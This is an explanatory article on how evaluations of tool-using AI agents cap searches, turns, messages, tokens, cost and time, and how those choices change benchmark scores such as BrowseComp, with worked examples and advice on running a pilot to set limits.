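# Limits on tool use in AI agent evaluations: search caps, turn limits, forced final answers and cost reporting

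## How a tool-using agent is tested and why its run must end

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can call tools such as a search engine, read what they return and decide what to do next. To test one, an evaluator gives it tasks with known answers and reports the share it gets right. A chatbot replies once to each question, but an agent can keep searching for as long as someone pays for the searches. The evaluator therefore has to end each attempt, or run, at some point, and when and how it ends changes the score.

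Much of the evidence on this comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 1,266 fact-seeking questions that are hard for people and language models but have short answers that are easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), each question writer picked a person, place or thing, chose several properties that together fit nothing else, and asked what had all of them. The answer to one question is the name of a short-lived television series of the 1990s, and the only clues are about three of its actors, such as a birth in Tennessee. The writers also checked that another person could not answer within ten minutes.

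The best system in OpenAI's original tests got about half the questions right. The leaderboard site Steel.dev now lists a top score of 92.2%. Chen and colleagues built a variant, BrowseComp-Plus, which keeps 830 of the questions. It replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so every agent searches the same material.

### One question from start to finish

An invented question in the same style is "Which botanist taught at a school that later became a hotel, lost a local election by fewer than ten votes, and had a moss named after her?" In this example, the right answer is Ida Sollner.

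The harness is the program around the model that runs the loop, executes the tools, enforces the limits and collects the answer. It first builds a prompt containing the question, instructions for formatting the answer, and a description of each tool. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools that search agents commonly have. The search tool takes a query and returns a list of results, each with a title, a snippet and a web address. The browse tool takes an address and returns the full text of the page.

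The harness sends the prompt to the model, and the model generates a reply. Each reply is one turn. In the first turn, the model writes its reasoning (the moss is probably the rarest clue) and then a tool call, which is a request to run a tool. Here the request is to search for mosses named after schoolteachers. The model cannot access the web itself, so the harness runs the search, adds the results to the conversation as a new message, and calls the model again with the whole conversation.

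In the second turn the model opens a page about a regional plant collection, which mentions three teachers. In the third it makes two search calls at once, for two of the teachers' names. In the fourth it opens an old newspaper report of an election that Sollner lost by six votes, and in the fifth it searches for her school and finds the hotel. In the sixth turn the model calls no tool and writes its final answer.

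That run took six turns and six tool calls (four searches and two page visits). The conversation has thirteen messages: the prompt, six replies from the model and six tool results. A limit of ten messages would have cut the run short, but a limit of ten turns or ten tool calls would have made no difference.

The last step is grading. In *BrowseComp*, a results page from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, a second language model acts as judge, comparing the agent's answer with the reference and marking it correct or incorrect. The judge treats "1988 to 1996" and "1988-96" as a match. An empty answer scores zero without being judged. In *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, Li (2026) advises testers to use the same judge for every model and to grade only the marked final answer, because the planning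 text around it misleads the judge.

Every turn adds text to the conversation, and a model can process only a limited amount at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words) and is about 200,000 tokens for several of the models in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026). In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus and found that snippets from search results took up 66–85% of the context, while the pages the agents opened took up 2–16%.

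Some harnesses use compaction to work around the context window limit. When the conversation reaches a set length, a separate model call summarises it and the agent continues from the summary. Li's harness does this at 200,000 tokens and tells the summarising model to copy the original question word for word. Li reports that without this instruction, the agent often has its findings but no longer has the question. It then asks the user to repeat the question, which scores zero.

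### Where the loop came from

The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a model to alternate between reasoning, acting and observing the result. Earlier work had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. In the question-answering tests, the model could look things up in Wikipedia in two ways or submit an answer with a "finish" action. Runs were already limited to seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, because more steps did not improve the results. When a run used up its steps without an answer, one variant fell back on a majority vote among answers the model had reached by reasoning alone.

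Liu and Zhu give the loop in formal terms. At step t the model has a history

hₜ = (q, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where q is the question, each τ a piece of reasoning, each a an action and each o the observation that came back. The model then draws its next reasoning and action from a probability distribution that depends on this history: (τₜ, aₜ) ~ π(· | hₜ). If aₜ is a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the result oₜ. If aₜ is an answer, the run ends. Nothing in the definition guarantees that an answer ever comes.

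### The ways a run can end

In practice a run ends in one of five ways:

- The agent gives a voluntary answer, meaning a final answer by its own choice before any limit stops it. It may be right, wrong, or an admission that the agent found nothing.
- The run reaches a limit that the tester set, for instance on turns, searches, tokens, money or minutes.
- The context window fills up, in a harness without compaction.
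- Something breaks, such as the search service or the connection to the model.
- The model refuses the task.

An agent may choose to answer before it has finished its work. The models in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* often gave up, or gave an unsure and wrong answer, long before their context windows were full. Telling them to continue, up to twice per run, made almost no difference. An agent can also finish in time but submit an answer the grader cannot use. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart to BrowseComp, groups incomplete runs and malformed output as one type of failure, although a higher limit could help only with the incomplete runs.

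Many runs end because the agent's context window is full. Liu and Zhu allowed each run 128 turns and 150 minutes. Depending on the agent, between 0.7% and 38.0% of runs ended without an answer. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight search agent, had the highest rate, and nearly all of its unanswered runs ended because they overflowed the context window. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes the training of an open model, limited its search agent to 200 tool calls, but about 10% of the agent's runs ended because they ran out of tokens or context. Almost none of those runs produced a correct answer.

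The harness reads a label returned with each model response to determine how the turn ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate labels for a natural end, a tool call, a refusal, a full context window, and a response that hit its length cap. In the last case the run need not end, because the harness can ask the model to continue. If the harness treats the cut-off response as a final answer, it will grade incomplete text.

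Li warns that when a search service starts rejecting requests, the program may not detect an error, because the message appears only inside the tool's result. The agent then works with fewer searches than the tester thinks, and its score drops for no obvious reason. Testers can look for these errors in the transcript, Anthropic's term for the complete record of a run, including its tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results.

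### Why testers set limits

*Setting Limits*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its testing software Inspect, warns that a model may keep working on a task it has no realistic chance of completing, and that a command it launches may hang indefinitely. In 2022, Yao and colleagues saw a simple version of this problem when their model repeated the same thoughts and actions and could not break out of the loop.

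Newer agents rarely repeat themselves so literally, but they do keep searching without result. Liu and Zhu split each run into episodes, each consisting of one search and the page visits that follow it. Across their six agents, 77.5–93.6% of episodes turned up no new evidence, and failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. Liu and Zhu think trouble finding the answer is at least as likely to cause a long search as to result from it, so the difference in length doesn't show that long searching causes wrong answers. If the trouble comes first, stopping such runs earlier saves money but does not make them succeed.

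Full test runs can be expensive. OpenRouter's best-scoring set-up cost 99 cents a question, so running all 1,266 BrowseComp questions at that rate would cost about $1,250, and each repeat run would cost the same again. According to Li, a full run of DeepSearchQA, a similar benchmark with 900 questions, costs a few hundred dollars and takes a couple of hours. Allabadi and colleagues cut BrowseComp to 120 questions because the whole set was too expensive for academic labs.

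Limits also make comparisons between agents fairer. Liu and colleagues define the agent's goal as the highest expected accuracy within a budget of tool calls. Each tool i has a maximum number of calls bᵢ, and the number of calls the agent makes on a given question, cᵢ, must satisfy cᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every tool and every question. Without such a constraint, a tester cannot tell whether an agent scored higher because it was better or because it made more searches.

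### Equal ability, different scores

Suppose agents A and B are identical. With no search limit, each would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, 50 of them within ten searches and the other 20 after eleven to forty. One tester allows A forty searches and reports 70%. Another stops B at ten, records no answer for the unfinished runs, and reports 50%. A third also stops B at ten but then asks for its best guess. B has found enough by then to answer 8 of the 20 slower questions correctly, so this tester reports 58%. Anyone comparing the published scores would wrongly conclude that A is the better agent.

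Real differences can be larger. In OpenRouter's August 2026 results, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, using Perplexity's search engine, scored 35.8% with a limit of one turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25. The ranking changed too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same search engine, was ahead of Opus 5 with one turn, at 46.3%, but behind it with 25, at 82.4%. OpenRouter also shows a run in which the agent was asked to identify a comic character who talks to the audience (Plastic Man). It used its one step on two broad searches and stopped without giving an answer to grade.

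It is difficult to work out afterwards how much of a low score comes from missing answers. In Liu and Zhu's test, Tongyi DeepResearch got 52.2% of all questions right, but 84.1% of those it answered. The higher figure overstates how well it would have done on the full set, because the questions where its context overflowed were harder than the rest. The other five agents scored only 10.5–59.0% on those questions.

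Limits are only one part of a harness. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 model in four harnesses at roughly similar cost, and its BrowseComp score ranged from 7% to 56%. The turn limits ranged from 10 to 150, but the harnesses also differed in their tools and in how they handled long conversations, so the gap cannot be attributed to the limits alone.

### What a run may use and what it does use

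A limit is the most of some resource that a run may use. Actual use is what the run consumed, and it can be far lower. Liu and colleagues measured both for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, with the same limit on searches and on page visits:

| Limit per tool | Average searches | Average page visits | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ | 10.5% |
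| 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ | 12.6% |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added about half a search per question. The agent usually stopped with most of its searches unused, either because it judged its answer good enough or because it was stuck. The accuracy figures are far below what current models reach, but the gap between the limit and actual use remains. Li's harness allows 10,000 uses of the search tool, and one of its demonstration questions, an easy one, took four tool calls and 56 seconds. Knowing that an agent was allowed 100 searches is therefore little help in estimating how many it used to reach its score.

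Average use can be misleading because it can make a limit look ample even when many runs end without an answer. Kimi K2.6, one of the stronger agents in Liu and Zhu's test, made a median of 22 searches per question under a limit of 128 turns, but 16.5% of its runs ended without an answer.

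## Choosing what to count: searches, tool calls, turns, messages, tokens or time

A tester who limits a run has to choose what to count, and agents that do the same amount of research can differ widely on that measure. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software has six built-in limits: messages, turns, tokens, cost, clock time and working time. It has no built-in limit on tool calls or searches, but the institute explains how testers can write their own.

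### Messages and turns

A message limit in Inspect covers every message in the conversation, including the opening instructions and question. Before each generation, Inspect stops the run if the message count has reached the limit. It also checks the count whenever the conversation changes, but then stops the run only if the count exceeds the limit.

Suppose Inspect's message limit is 30 and the conversation opens with two messages, the instructions and the question. An agent that makes one tool call per turn adds two messages each time, its own reply and the tool's result. After 14 turns and 14 calls, the conversation has 2 + (14 × 2) = 30 messages, so Inspect does not allow a fifteenth generation. An agent that makes three calls per turn adds four messages each time and reaches 30 after seven turns and 21 calls. If an agent's last generation was a tool call, it has not answered, but Inspect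 still scores the run, nearly always as incorrect.

If a run has a limit of L messages, starts with m messages and includes k tool calls in every turn, the agent gets (L − m) / (k + 1) generations, rounded up. The table shows the results for the 30-message limit, with a 14-turn limit for comparison.

| Calls per turn | Generations within 30 messages | Calls within 30 messages | Calls if the last generation is an answer | Calls within 14 turns |
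|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 18 | 42 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 18 | 84 |

Under the message limit, the agent that makes six calls at once gets more calls than the others but only four generations, so it has few chances to react to what it finds. A turn limit gives every agent the same number of chances to react, but it lets an agent that makes several calls at once search far more.

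Message counts also depend on how the harness stores the conversation. In Li's harness, Anthropic's servers run the tools and return the results inside the model's reply, so the demonstration question that took four tool calls produced only two messages, the question and the reply. Compaction, which replaces old messages with a summary, also lowers the count. Inspect counts only the messages currently in the conversation, so an agent whose harness compacts repeatedly may never reach the message limit.

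Turn counts do not have this problem. Inspect adds one turn each time the model completes a generation that the agent asked for. Retries after failed requests and the summaries needed for compaction do not use extra turns.

The definition of a turn varies between harnesses. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents on making scientific programs run faster, counts "steps". A step is one model reply, however many tool calls it contains, so it is the same as a turn in Inspect. In Li's harness, a turn is one request to Anthropic's servers, and the model may go through many rounds of tool use before the request returns. On the demonstration question, the model wrote and ran code four times, with some reasoning in between, and then answered, all of which the harness recorded as one turn. Its default limit of 100 turns is therefore much looser than the same limit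 in a harness that counts every round.

### What counts as one search

A limit on tool calls gives an agent the same number of calls whether it makes them together or one at a time. But one call can involve much more work than another.

Chen and colleagues report "search calls", the average number of times an agent uses the search tool per question. In BrowseComp-Plus, each call returns the top five results and shows the first 512 tokens of each. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to write research reports with a search tool that accepts up to two queries per call and returns up to three results for each query. Its page-visit tool also accepts two addresses at once. The agents make one tool call per turn and have at most 20 turns, including the one for the report. An agent that only searched before writing its report could make 19 search calls containing up to 38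 queries.

The difference can be much larger when the model writes code. The model in Li's harness cannot call the search tool directly, so it writes Python code that runs searches and opens pages. Only what the code prints comes back into the conversation. Anthropic calls this programmatic tool calling. According to Li, the agent may fetch more than 50 pages for a single question.

The harness's `tool_calls` counter adds one for each tool-use block in the model's reply. In the printed example it shows four, one for each run of code in the transcript. The transcript does not list the searches and page fetches inside those runs, so the count does not show how much the agent searched. When Li ran the same question again, the counter reached 11. The model may have done more research the second time, or it may have divided its code differently. The tool's instructions limit how long each run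 of code may last, which leads the model to split long series of searches into shorter runs.

With a limit of 20 tool calls, an agent that calls the search tool directly can make 20 searches, while an agent that runs ten searches in each code-execution call can make 200.

Anthropic's search tool has a limit, `max_uses`, which counts individual searches, including failed ones. According to Anthropic, the limit applies to one turn, which can span several requests if the harness resumes a paused run. Searches that the model called directly before the pause still count after it, but searches that it ran from code do not. An agent that searches from code can therefore make more than `max_uses` searches in a run that pauses.

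According to Anthropic, searching from code has been the default since version 20260209 of the tool, and testers who want direct calls have to request them in the settings. A tester who updates the tool without changing the settings may get a different limit, even though the number set for it is the same.

Testers who run their own search tool can avoid most of these problems by logging every query it receives, because the number of logged queries does not depend on how the agent groups its calls.

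### How much a search is worth

Twenty queries to a good search engine return more useful information than twenty queries to a poor one. Chen and colleagues could measure this difference because every agent in BrowseComp-Plus searches the same documents. They tested each model with two search engines. BM25 is an older method that matches keywords, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a neural network to match queries to documents by meaning.

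| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Searches with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3 | Searches with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 23.23 | 70.1% | 21.74 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 25.93 | 63.5% | 23.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 10.35 | 35.4% | 8.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 9.95 | 36.8% | 9.03 |

All four models got more questions right and made fewer searches with the Qwen3 search engine than with BM25. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 more than doubled their scores. Chen and colleagues also tested the engines without an agent by entering each full question as a query. On average, BM25's top five results contained 1.2% of the documents that supported the answer, and Qwen3's contained 14.5%.

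A limit that counts only searches leaves out other tool use, which can affect accuracy. When Chen and colleagues also let GPT-4.1 open full documents, its accuracy with the Qwen3 engine rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. It opened about two documents per question and made slightly more searches than before.

These comparisons are harder on the live web because search companies do not publish their methods and can change them at any time. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, which is closer to its score with BM25 than to its score with Qwen3. A limit of 20 searches therefore means little unless the tester also reports which search engine the agent used, how many results each search returned and how much text the agent saw from each result.

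A model can answer some questions correctly without searching. GPT-5 got 26.2% of the questions right without a search tool, and Chen and colleagues suspect that its training data included BrowseComp questions. Dividing a model's score by its number of searches would attribute these answers to searching too.

### Tokens and cost

Inspect's token limit normally covers both input and output tokens in a run. The harness resends the conversation at every turn, so an agent that makes its calls one at a time uses more tokens than one that makes the same calls together. In the first version of *Accelerate Bench*, an agent based on Tencent's model Hy4-Preview averaged 538 steps and 49.5 million tokens per task. That is about 92,000 tokens per step, most of which must have been text the model had already received.

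A tester can instead limit only output tokens, which include the model's reasoning. Long conversations then don't use up the limit faster, but reading doesn't count either, so an agent can open as many long pages as fit in its context window. Inspect also accepts a formula, such as one-tenth of the input tokens plus all output tokens.

The choice makes a large difference even for a short run. On Li's demonstration question, the harness recorded 3,842 output tokens, 130 new input tokens and 39,703 cached input tokens, which the server had stored from earlier rounds. The total is 3,842 tokens if the tester counts only output, about 7,800 by Inspect's example formula, and 43,675 if the tester counts all three.

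Agents that search by running code have an advantage under a token limit. Their code can read dozens of pages and print a few lines, and the model receives only those lines. An agent that opens the same pages directly receives the full text and reaches the limit much sooner.

Token counts are also hard to compare between companies, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way and has its own rules for counting reasoning. *Accelerate Bench* therefore treats its token counts as a record of use, not as a common measure of computation. For three of its twelve agents, the harness did not report complete counts.

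Testers can exempt some work from the limit. UK AISI's reference page *inspect_ai.util* suggests doing this for side tasks such as summarizing or planning. Two testers with the same token limit can therefore allow different amounts of work if only one exempts planning.

To apply a cost limit, Inspect calculates the cost during the run from prices the tester supplies for the model's input, output, cache writes and cache reads. If the tester sets a cost limit but leaves out a model's prices, Inspect raises an error. Under the same cost limit, a cheaper model can use more tokens. At the prices in UK AISI's example file, $2 pays for 20 million new input tokens from GPT-6 Luna but only one million from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

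Inspect calculates cost only from tokens, so fees for a search service do not count towards the limit. The limit also excludes the use of models that approve or review the agent's tool calls, although the reported cost includes it. A run can therefore cost more than its limit without any error.

### Clock time and working time

Clock time is the only one of Inspect's six limits that can interrupt a command while it is running. Inspect checks the other limits at certain points, mostly when it calls the model. If a command hangs, the agent never gets to its next turn, so a limit on turns, messages, tokens or cost will not stop the command.

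The disadvantage of a time limit is that time depends on things other than the agent. A model on fast servers gets more turns in an hour than an equally good model on slow ones, and the same agent may score lower on a day when the servers are busy. Li's harness retries a failed request up to 20 times, and the waiting would count towards a time limit.

Working time is meant to solve this. It is clock time minus the time a run spends waiting, for instance for a free connection to the model, for a retry after a failed request, or for a person to approve a tool call. However, Inspect cannot always separate waiting from working. For some model providers, it cannot separate a successful request from the retries before it, so it counts both as work. It can also count too little, because it leaves out time when a program keeps running in the background while the agent waits for the model. UK AISI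 warns that a run can last much longer than its working-time limit.

*Accelerate Bench* gives each agent eight hours per task. A time limit suits this test because agents spend much of their time compiling and running programs, and a badly configured command can take far longer than a good one. In one run, an agent's program took 11 minutes with its default setting, based on the host machine's 192 processors, and 1.5 seconds with four threads (parallel streams of work), though each version would count as one tool call.

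A time limit can also restart by accident. When a technical failure interrupted a run in the first version of *Accelerate Bench*, the continuation kept the earlier conversation but got a new eight-hour limit. In one set of 91 continued runs, ten took more than eight hours in total. The median total was under three hours, so the extra time probably made no difference to most of these runs.

### The same agents, counted in different ways

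*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports turns, tool calls, output tokens and cost for the same runs. It has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agents see screenshots and control the computer with clicks, typing and commands. Each run is limited to 500 turns. Some agents could make several tool calls per turn (batching), while others could make only one. The table gives averages per task for six of the nine set-ups.

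| Agent | Tasks completed | Turns | Tool calls | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batching | 20.6% | 103 | 482 | 224,000 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one call per turn | 18.5% | 191 | 191 | 259,500 | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batching | 18.2% | 161 | 597 | 150,000 | $33.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call per turn | 13.9% | 318 | 318 | 150,500 | $35.80 |
| GPT-5.5, batching | 13.0% | 95 | 150 | 37,100 | $25.50 |
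| MiniMax M3, one call per turn | 4.6% | 327 | 327 | 70,800 | $2.40 |

Claude Opus 4.8 used the most output tokens and cost the most, but with batching it took fewer turns than every agent except GPT-5.5. MiniMax M3 cost the least and took the most turns. For Opus 4.7 with batching, the paper's text gives about 190 turns and its table gives 161, but the pattern is the same with either figure.

The choice of limit would therefore determine which agents are stopped. Going by the averages, a limit of 200,000 output tokens would stop only Opus 4.8, while a limit of 150 turns would stop every agent except GPT-5.5 and the batching version of Opus 4.8.

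Batching halved Opus 4.7's turns and nearly doubled its tool calls, but its output tokens hardly changed. It also completed 4.3 percentage points more tasks with batching, though that is only about five tasks out of 108. For this model, a limit on output tokens would have affected the two versions almost equally. A turn limit would have given an advantage to the version with batching, and a tool-call limit to the version without it.

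### Matching the limit to the purpose

The best unit to count depends on what the tester wants to find out. For each purpose, a fair comparison requires keeping some other conditions the same.

| Purpose | What to limit | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how well models search | Queries that reach the search engine | Search engine, results per query, other tools |
| Compare how well models use feedback from their tools | Turns | Harness, and the number of calls allowed per turn |
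| Compare agents that have different harnesses | Cost | Date of the prices, and whether search fees count |
| Test agents that write and run programs | Clock time, or working time | Processors, memory, number of runs at once |
| Test agents for people who are waiting for a result | Clock time | Server load, number of runs at once |

Turns are also a reasonable choice for agents that control a screen. *OSWORLD 2.0* points out that every turn adds a delay and another chance for the screen to change before the agent acts. A message limit is hard to recommend for any comparison because the message count depends so much on how the harness stores tool results. It can still catch an agent stuck in a loop, as long as the harness does not use compaction.

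Whatever the main limit is, the tester needs a second one in a different unit, because a limit can stop a run only if the run keeps using the unit being counted. An agent that goes on reasoning without searching will never reach a search limit, and a command that hangs uses no tokens. Clock time is the natural second limit because it runs out whatever the agent does. UK AISI recommends always setting a clock-time limit alongside a working-time limit, and its example allows 10 minutes of working time and 30 minutes of clock time. It also stops any single command after 3 minutes, so that one command cannot use up all the run's time.

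The second limit should be loose enough that few runs reach it. Otherwise it becomes the real limit, and the published one is misleading. The context window can also become the real limit if the harness does not use compaction. The agents in *Dr.Credit* have 20 turns but a context window of only 32,768 tokens, and one search can return up to 4,096 tokens. Eight results of that length would fill the window, so an agent that gets long results may run out of space before using half its turns.

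## Choosing how high to set the limit

Published limits on searches differ by a factor of 1,000. *K-BrowseComp* allows ten searches per question, which is the default in search_evals, a testing program from the search company Perplexity. The harness in Li's guide to Anthropic's models allows 10,000.

Most limits fall somewhere in between. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends settings for its model Kimi K2.6 in *Best Practices for Benchmarking*. In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained an open search agent and tested it on BrowseComp. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) had agents help a simulated patient get care, for instance by finding out which insurer pays for a new walker. The table lists the limits from these three sources and from two tests in earlier sections.

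| Test | Limits per question or task |
|---|---|
| Korean web questions | 10 searches |
| Image questions with Python, Kimi K2.6 | 50 steps; 64,000 tokens per step and 256,000 in total |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Liu and Zhu's six agents | 128 turns; 150 minutes |
| BrowseComp, DeepDive | 128 turns |
| Patient advocacy | 150 actions; 300 model replies |
| BrowseComp and other search tests, Kimi K2.6 | 300 steps; 48,000 tokens per step and 256,000 in total |
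| Computer tasks, OSWORLD 2.0 | 500 turns |
| BrowseComp, Anthropic's models | 10,000 uses each of the search and page-fetch tools; 100 requests to the server; a budget of 3 million tokens, which the harness tells the model |

These tests cannot be ranked from strict to generous because they count different things. Kimi K2.6 can also run out of tokens long before it runs out of steps. At 48,000 tokens per step, it would pass its total of 256,000 in the sixth step. It could use all 300 steps only if it averaged about 850 tokens per step or the harness removed old text to make room. Kimi recommends some form of context management for searches with many steps.

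Restarts can make the real limit higher than the published one. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026) sets a different turn limit for each benchmark. If the agent reaches the limit without a valid answer, the harness discards the conversation and starts again from the question alone. With a limit of T turns and R restarts, the agent can use up to (R + 1) × T turns on one question, so a limit of 100 turns with two restarts allows 300.

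The right budget also depends on the benchmark. According to Li, Anthropic reported its BrowseComp score with a budget of 3 million tokens and compaction. For DeepSearchQA, the limit was 1 million tokens in a single context window, and most questions used far fewer. Li's program raises an error if a run is still going after 100 requests. Li advises testers to catch the error so that the question scores zero and the test continues.

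### Ability or performance on a budget

A tester who wants to know what an agent can do needs a limit high enough that few runs reach it. This matters most in safety tests, where the result is falsely reassuring if the harness stops an agent shortly before it would have broken into a computer system.

A tester who wants to know how well an agent will work in a product should use the product's own limit. A company that will pay for only 20 searches per question has little use for the agent's score with 200. The rest of the set-up should match the product too, including the search engine and what happens when the searches run out.

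A model's scores under two different limits can be far apart, as Claude Opus 5's were in OpenRouter's tests with one turn and with 25. A reader who sees only one score needs to know which limit produced it.

The same problem affects comparisons with people. *K-BrowseComp* gave 60 of its questions to four native Korean speakers, who had 30 minutes per question and could use search engines but not AI. They answered nine correctly (15%) and seven incorrectly, and ran out of time on the other 44. GPT-5.5 got 26 of the same questions right (43%) with its ten searches. The human score measures what people can find in half an hour. With unlimited time, it could have been anywhere from 15% to 88%, depending on how many of the 44 unfinished questions they solved.

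There are also good reasons to keep a limit fairly low. *K-BrowseComp* kept the default of ten searches so that all models had the same allowance. Vasudevan and colleagues set their limit of 150 actions to prevent brute force, where an agent tries one option after another until something works. Lu and colleagues used a lower limit to save time while training their agent. They tested each new version on 266 BrowseComp questions with a limit of 75 turns, and raised the limit to 128 turns for the full set of 1,266. This is sensible as long as nobody compares scores from the two tests.

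### Running a pilot

The limits that other testers use are a weak guide, because agents, tools and questions all differ. A small trial before the main test, called a pilot, gives better information:

1. Choose about 100 questions that are as hard as those in the main test but, if possible, not part of it. Use the same harness, search engine and model settings as in the main test.
2. Set a generous limit, several times higher than most runs should need.
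3. For each run, record the turn in which the agent gave its voluntary answer and whether the answer was right. If the agent gave none, record what ended the run.
4. Calculate the accuracy and the truncation rate (the share of runs that reach a limit without a voluntary answer) for a series of lower limits, and plot both.
5. If accuracy is still rising or truncation still falling at the highest limit, raise it and continue the unfinished runs.
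6. Fix the limit and write it down before the main test starts.

The last step prevents a tester from looking at the main results and then choosing the limit at which a favoured agent does best.

The fourth step needs no extra runs. Suppose the pilot has N runs. At a limit of L turns,

truncation rate T(L) = (runs with no voluntary answer by turn L) / N

accuracy A(L) = (runs with a correct voluntary answer by turn L) / N.

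One pilot with a generous limit also gives the results for every lower limit, provided the agent does not know its limit and the harness scores unfinished runs as wrong. Under these conditions, the agent behaves the same up to turn L as it would have with a limit of L. If the agent knows its limit, it may pace itself differently, so each limit needs its own pilot.

The next table shows an invented pilot with 100 runs and a limit of 200 turns.

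| Limit in turns | Runs with a voluntary answer | Truncation rate | Accuracy | Share correct among newly finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 70% | 24% | 24 of 30 |
| 25 | 58 | 42% | 44% | 20 of 28 |
| 50 | 78 | 22% | 56% | 12 of 20 |
| 100 | 90 | 10% | 61% | 5 of 12 |
| 150 | 93 | 7% | 62% | 1 of 3 |
| 200 | 94 | 6% | 62% | 0 of 1 |

A limit of 25 turns would be far too low for measuring ability, because it stops 42% of the runs and misses 18 correct answers. By 100 turns, both curves are nearly flat. Raising the limit from 100 to 200 uses up to 850 more turns in total and adds one correct answer. A tester with a small budget could reasonably choose 100 and publish the 10% truncation rate next to the score.

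The truncation rate also shows how much a higher limit could add. Raising the limit changes nothing for runs that have already finished, so for any higher limit M,

A(L) ≤ A(M) ≤ A(L) + T(L).

At 100 turns, accuracy is 61% and 10% of runs are truncated, so a higher limit could raise this pilot's accuracy to at most 71%. At 200 turns, this upper bound falls to 68%. If many runs are still truncated at the highest limit the tester can afford, the bound is too loose to be useful, and the score measures only what the agent does within that limit.

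A pilot of 100 runs can miss small gains. In the example, raising the limit from 150 to 200 turns added no correct answers. If the true gain were three percentage points, about one such pilot in 20 would still show none, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Using more questions or repeating runs makes a miss less likely. For reasoning benchmarks, Kimi recommends at least 500 to 1,000 samples, for example 32 runs on each of 30 mathematics problems.

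The pilot should include the agents that take the most actions, because they are the ones a limit affects. In the patient-advocacy test, Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, used an average of 127 actions per case and reached the limit of 150 in 54% of its runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash used an average of 46 and never reached the limit, so a pilot with that model alone would have suggested that 150 was ample.

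If the tester knows a solution to a task, the limit must allow at least as many steps as that solution takes. Vasudevan and colleagues used software to find a safe route through each of their 47 cases, and the routes took between 2 and 45 operations. A second program then repeated each route with only the tools and information an agent would have, and confirmed that the limit of 150 actions makes no case impossible. The limit still has to be well above the minimum, because an agent has to find the route and will make some mistakes.

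### What happened when testers raised the limit

The effect of raising the limit depends on how many runs the old limit was stopping. Claude Opus 5 gained a lot from extra turns in OpenRouter's tests. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro left most of its extra calls unused and gained little.

*K-BrowseComp* compared limits of 10 and 20 searches on a fixed sample of 100 questions, with the same prompt, search engine and grading. With the higher limit, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 29% to 28%, and the score of K-EXAONE, a Korean model, rose from 12% to 16%. Both changes are too small to show that the limit had an effect. Even if K-EXAONE got four more questions right and no others wrong, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

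These results also do not show that ten searches were enough for the other models. In its wrong runs on the main set of 300 questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 9.80 of the ten allowed searches, so at least 80% of those runs must have used all ten. Gemma's wrong runs averaged 8.10, so the limit probably affected fewer of them. *K-BrowseComp* did not test DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, with 20 searches.

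The choice of search engine affected Gemma's accuracy more than the limit did. When *K-BrowseComp* replaced Perplexity's search engine with Exa's and kept the limit at ten, Gemma's accuracy fell from 29% to 17%, while K-EXAONE's rose from 12% to 15%. A tester who changes the search engine should therefore repeat the pilot.

Two studies of older agents found that accuracy rose with the limit. Lu and colleagues tested DeepDive-32B with different limits on tool calls, and its accuracy rose steadily with the limit on both BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH. QwQ-32B, the model they had started from, answered about 15% of the BrowseComp-ZH questions correctly without any tools. DeepDive-32B did better than that only when it was allowed more than 16 calls, so a test with a limit of eight would have shown no benefit from searching.

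In *DeepAgent*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026) varied the maximum number of actions for two agents on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Both agents generally did better as the limit rose, and the gap between them widened.

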